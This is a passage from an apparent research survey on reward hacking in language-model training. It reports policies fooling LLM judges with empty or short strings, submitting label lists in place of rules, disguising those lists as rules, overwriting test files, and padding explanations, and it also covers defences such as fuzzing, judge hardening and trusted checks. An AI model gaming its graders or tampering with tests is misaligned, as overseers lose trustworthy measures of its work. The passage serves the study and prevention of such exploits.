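An empty answer contains no argument, flattery or hidden instruction, so it is hard to call it an attempt to persuade the judge. The runs differed only in their random seed, and half of them never collapsed. Both facts point to blind reinforcement. With half the runs collapsing, a developer who tried this judge in a single run would have had roughly an even chance of concluding that it was safe. That estimate is imprecise, because five collapses in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

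Attacking a judge directly can overstate or understate the weaknesses that a policy would find. Li and colleagues searched for short strings to which the judge itself assigned high probability, and pushed false positive rates above 90 per cent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to the text reached at most 58 per cent on judges built on Llama models and 23 per cent on those built on Qwen and Gemma models, so the search exaggerated what a policy was likely to find. In contrast, Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited a process reward model that had resisted gradient-based attacks.

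Policies also take much longer to find some errors than others. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers put eight biases into judges. Policies began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

A more capable judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In a study of judges for open-ended writing, policies hacked the judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever the judge's size. Training against judges that reasoned first produced policies whose outputs also fooled the gold judge, a more trusted model that the researchers used to measure true quality. On one creative-writing benchmark, these outputs won 89.6 per cent of comparisons. This is worse for the developer than an ordinary hack, because the training reward and the gold judge's reward rise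 together, leaving no gap to notice.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Fixed metrics are also subject to adversarial Goodhart, since policies trained against programs find comparable exploits. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the logic problems whose checker accepted lists of labels in place of rules. Each problem describes several trains and marks some as eastbound, and the model has to find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

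Helff and colleagues detect the lists by renaming every train and car while leaving colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because the names in it no longer refer to anything.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 problems, in four tiers of difficulty, to models trained with and without rewards from automatic checks. The models they classed as trained without such rewards never submitted a list that passed. Several of the others did, most often GPT-5 nano, which found a real rule on only 3 per cent of the hardest problems. Across all the models, 40 lists came from the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 from the harder half. The comparison between the groups is suggestive, but the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

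Their own training experiment provides firmer evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one against the original checker and the other against the version that renames objects. After 500 steps, the first policy's proxy score was about 3.5 points above its true reward, on a scale with a maximum of 10. Its true reward had stopped rising but not collapsed, as in the plateaus that Egashira and colleagues produced with planted phrases.

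Some of the cheating looks more like the result of reasoning than of luck. GPT-5 mini submitted no lists at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. More thinking also went with more honest success. On the hardest problems, the share for which the model found a real rule rose from 8 to 44 per cent. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go partly into finding shortcuts. The figures fit that, but most of the gain on the hardest problems came from real solutions.

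GPT-5 also sometimes disguised a list as a rule by writing a condition that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues think this suggests that training rewards concealment as well as cheating. That is possible, but the original checker gives plain and disguised lists the same score, and the model may have been following the instruction to write a rule. Helff and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

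### Tests that the policy can overwrite

The logic checker stayed the same throughout training, but a policy that writes code may be able to alter the program that grades its code. Gupta and Joshi report two studies of this.

Khalifa and colleagues gave policies programming puzzles and access to the file containing the tests. They first fine-tuned six models on worked examples from another model, only 1.2 per cent of which contained tampering. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the worked examples also learned to tamper, but their true reward levelled off. At the peak, 80 to 90 per cent of outputs involved tampering. A similar proportion of models learned to tamper in both groups (a third and a quarter), so in such a small sample the examples seem to have affected the amount of harm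 more than whether tampering appeared.

Wu and colleagues found that early attempts to overwrite the grader often failed. The policy then stopped tampering for a while, but returned to it and eventually succeeded, most readily when it was earning little reward from honest work. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9 per cent of its outputs and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems. Trial and error would produce this pattern without any persistence by the policy, because failed attempts earn nothing and become rarer until one of the few remaining attempts works.

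A policy can tamper with a compiler or a formal proof checker by replacing it, so these checks are not exempt even if a model cannot trick them, as Srivastava and Aggarwal argued in the clearest claim for exemption. Scores can also be wrong without tampering, because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, and the person or program that translated the original problem into that statement may have made a mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that listed 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors confirmed mechanically. They included trivially true statements, which inflate scores, and statements that nobody could prove, which lower them.

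### A hand-written rule and a judge on the same task

In most of these experiments, the true reward is another grader or a set of tests that may itself have faults. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the role of the person asking. The policy must explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. Since there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, another program can work out which sets of features were enough to determine the decision.

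The exact score combines precision, the share of the named features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the policy named:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

(It also subtracts small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.) One common hand-written substitute scores only sufficiency, meaning whether the named features would be enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features mattered and the policy names eight, including those three. The answer gets full marks for sufficiency, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so the exact score is 0.55.

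They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each of several graders. The policy's exact score before training was 0.731.

| Grader used in training | Exact score after training | Features named, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 | 5.3, 3.9 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667 | 6.0, 7.5 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1, 7.4 |
| Stated decision only | 0.714 | 6.2, 4.6 |
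| Score based on a language model's reading | 0.865 | 5.3, 4.2 |

The policy trained on sufficiency scored 0.940 on that measure while its explanations got worse. It had learned to name nearly every feature, which was predictable because the rule doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. When the reward checked only the stated decision, the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because almost every output already had the right decision.

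The policy trained with the language model did about as well as those trained on the exact score, one of which reached 0.905 with a different seed. This counts against the idea that judges are always the weaker kind of grader, but the test was easy for a judge because the language model only had to report which features an explanation named, and the exact formula calculated the score from those features. Arunkumar and colleagues ran this condition once, for 150 steps, and some of the policies described by Gupta and Joshi took much longer than that to exploit a judge.

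When they repeated the work on a second software framework, training on sufficiency did harm in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss relative to training on the exact score was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a policy will exploit this rule, but a poor guide to how much it will lose by doing so.

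They also proposed a way to spot a dangerous grader before training. Selection error is the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two outputs. It was 0.208 for the grader that scored sufficiency and 0.504, no better than chance, for the one that scored the stated decision. Judged by selection error alone, the second grader would seem more dangerous, but the first did more harm. They therefore add two measurements: the share of steps in which the policy receives any learning signal, and whether the grader tends to score too high or too low. In both sets of experiments, graders that scored too high did more damage for a given amount of selection error reaching the policy, though the exact coefficients did not carry over from one set to the other.

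### Where each kind of grader is exposed

Wang and colleagues separate attacks on the evaluator from attacks on its environment. The first kind uses an output that the evaluator misjudges. The second changes something the evaluator depends on, such as a test file, a log or a camera's view of the scene.

Learned graders are exposed to the first kind because a network outputs a score for any text, even an empty one. Unit tests are exposed to the second kind because they run code the policy wrote, often on the same machine as the tests. A program that compares two short answers has little exposure to either, so the case for fixed metrics looked strongest for this kind of check.

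However, the second kind of attack depends on what the policy can reach, not on how anyone made the grader. A judge or a program that reads logs written by the policy is open to false logs. The two kinds of attack also don't cover every case. The lists of trains and the padded explanations exploited hand-written rules without persuading a judge or touching a file. Wang and colleagues would class the lists separately, as outputs that a grader can't distinguish from good ones because it checks too little. A policy that can only write text can still exploit a fixed metric with that fault.

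### Hardening a judge

The obvious way to repair a judge is to train it on the inputs that fooled it. According to Gupta and Joshi, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on strings they had found by searching, then trained new policies against it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. The average fell much further because a few runs with many false positives had raised it. This fine-tuning prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

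That is a large improvement, but a fresh search found new strings that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning had removed some errors and made others rarer, but the remaining errors were still unknown. Li and colleagues tested only one pairing of policy and judge, so it is unknown whether a stronger policy would find the new strings. Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler method, training the judge on responses cut off after the opening and labelled incorrect. This reduced false positives on their stock phrases to 0.1 per cent, but they did not train a policy against this judge.

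Developers can also give a judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use simulated phone apps, matches fixed fields such as identifiers exactly and uses a language model only for flexible text. On 450 human-labelled attempts, 99 per cent of those this checker accepted were correct, compared with 53 per cent of those accepted by a language model judging alone. The checker also accepted a larger share of the correct attempts. The attempts did not come from policies trained against either checker, so the result shows that this checker is more accurate but not necessarily harder to exploit.

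### Fuzzing a rule

Developers can test hand-written checkers by fuzzing, a software-testing technique that automatically generates many awkward inputs and looks for ones the program handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to checkers for mathematics, for structured commands to software tools and for code. He deliberately put bugs in each checker and compared it with a stricter version. The faulty checkers accepted 83, 87 and 56 per cent of the incorrect inputs respectively, and the strict versions accepted none.

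Fuzzing also showed which repairs worked. The faulty mathematics checker took the first number it found as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong inputs. Requiring a marked final answer cut that number to 28. A check for contradictory answers made no difference on these inputs, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ray wrote the bugs, the strict checkers and the program that generated the inputs. He acknowledges that the strict versions are not proven correct. He also trained no language model. His simulated policies chose among templates, some of which already contained the exploits, so it is unsurprising that a random search always found one within four attempts for mathematics and tool commands.

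Ray's test of existing software is more informative. The answer-matching program math-verify accepted 10 of the 60 inputs that he had labelled incorrect. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but the policy had not marked it as its final answer, and some developers would count that as correct. A stricter checker rejected all ten. It could read only 76 of the 100 inputs, compared with 90 for math-verify, but it still accepted all 40 correct ones. However, the inputs were simple arithmetic, and strict checkers have rejected many correct answers on harder material.

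One advantage of repairing a rule over hardening a judge is that people can confirm the repair by reasoning about the rule instead of searching for counterexamples. After Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, for example, they could establish from the checker's design that no list of the old names would pass. Tampering also has definite remedies, such as keeping the tests where the policy cannot write to them. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which securing the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. However, each of these repairs blocks only one kind of exploit, and somebody has to notice it first.

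### Adding a trusted check to training

A developer who can't find the error in advance may still be able to use an accurate grader some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checkers and a correct one. When the fault would have caused a plateau, using the correct checker once every ten steps reduced it to a delay. With the "python" fault, the policy still collapsed when the correct checker was used that often, and preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

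In most cases the policy kept using the trigger even when its accuracy recovered. It learned to produce correct outputs that included the trigger, which passed both checkers. Because the faulty checker then accepted every output, it provided no learning signal, and all further progress came from the steps with the correct checker. Occasional access to a trusted checker can therefore protect the policy's performance without removing the behavior it learned from the faulty one.
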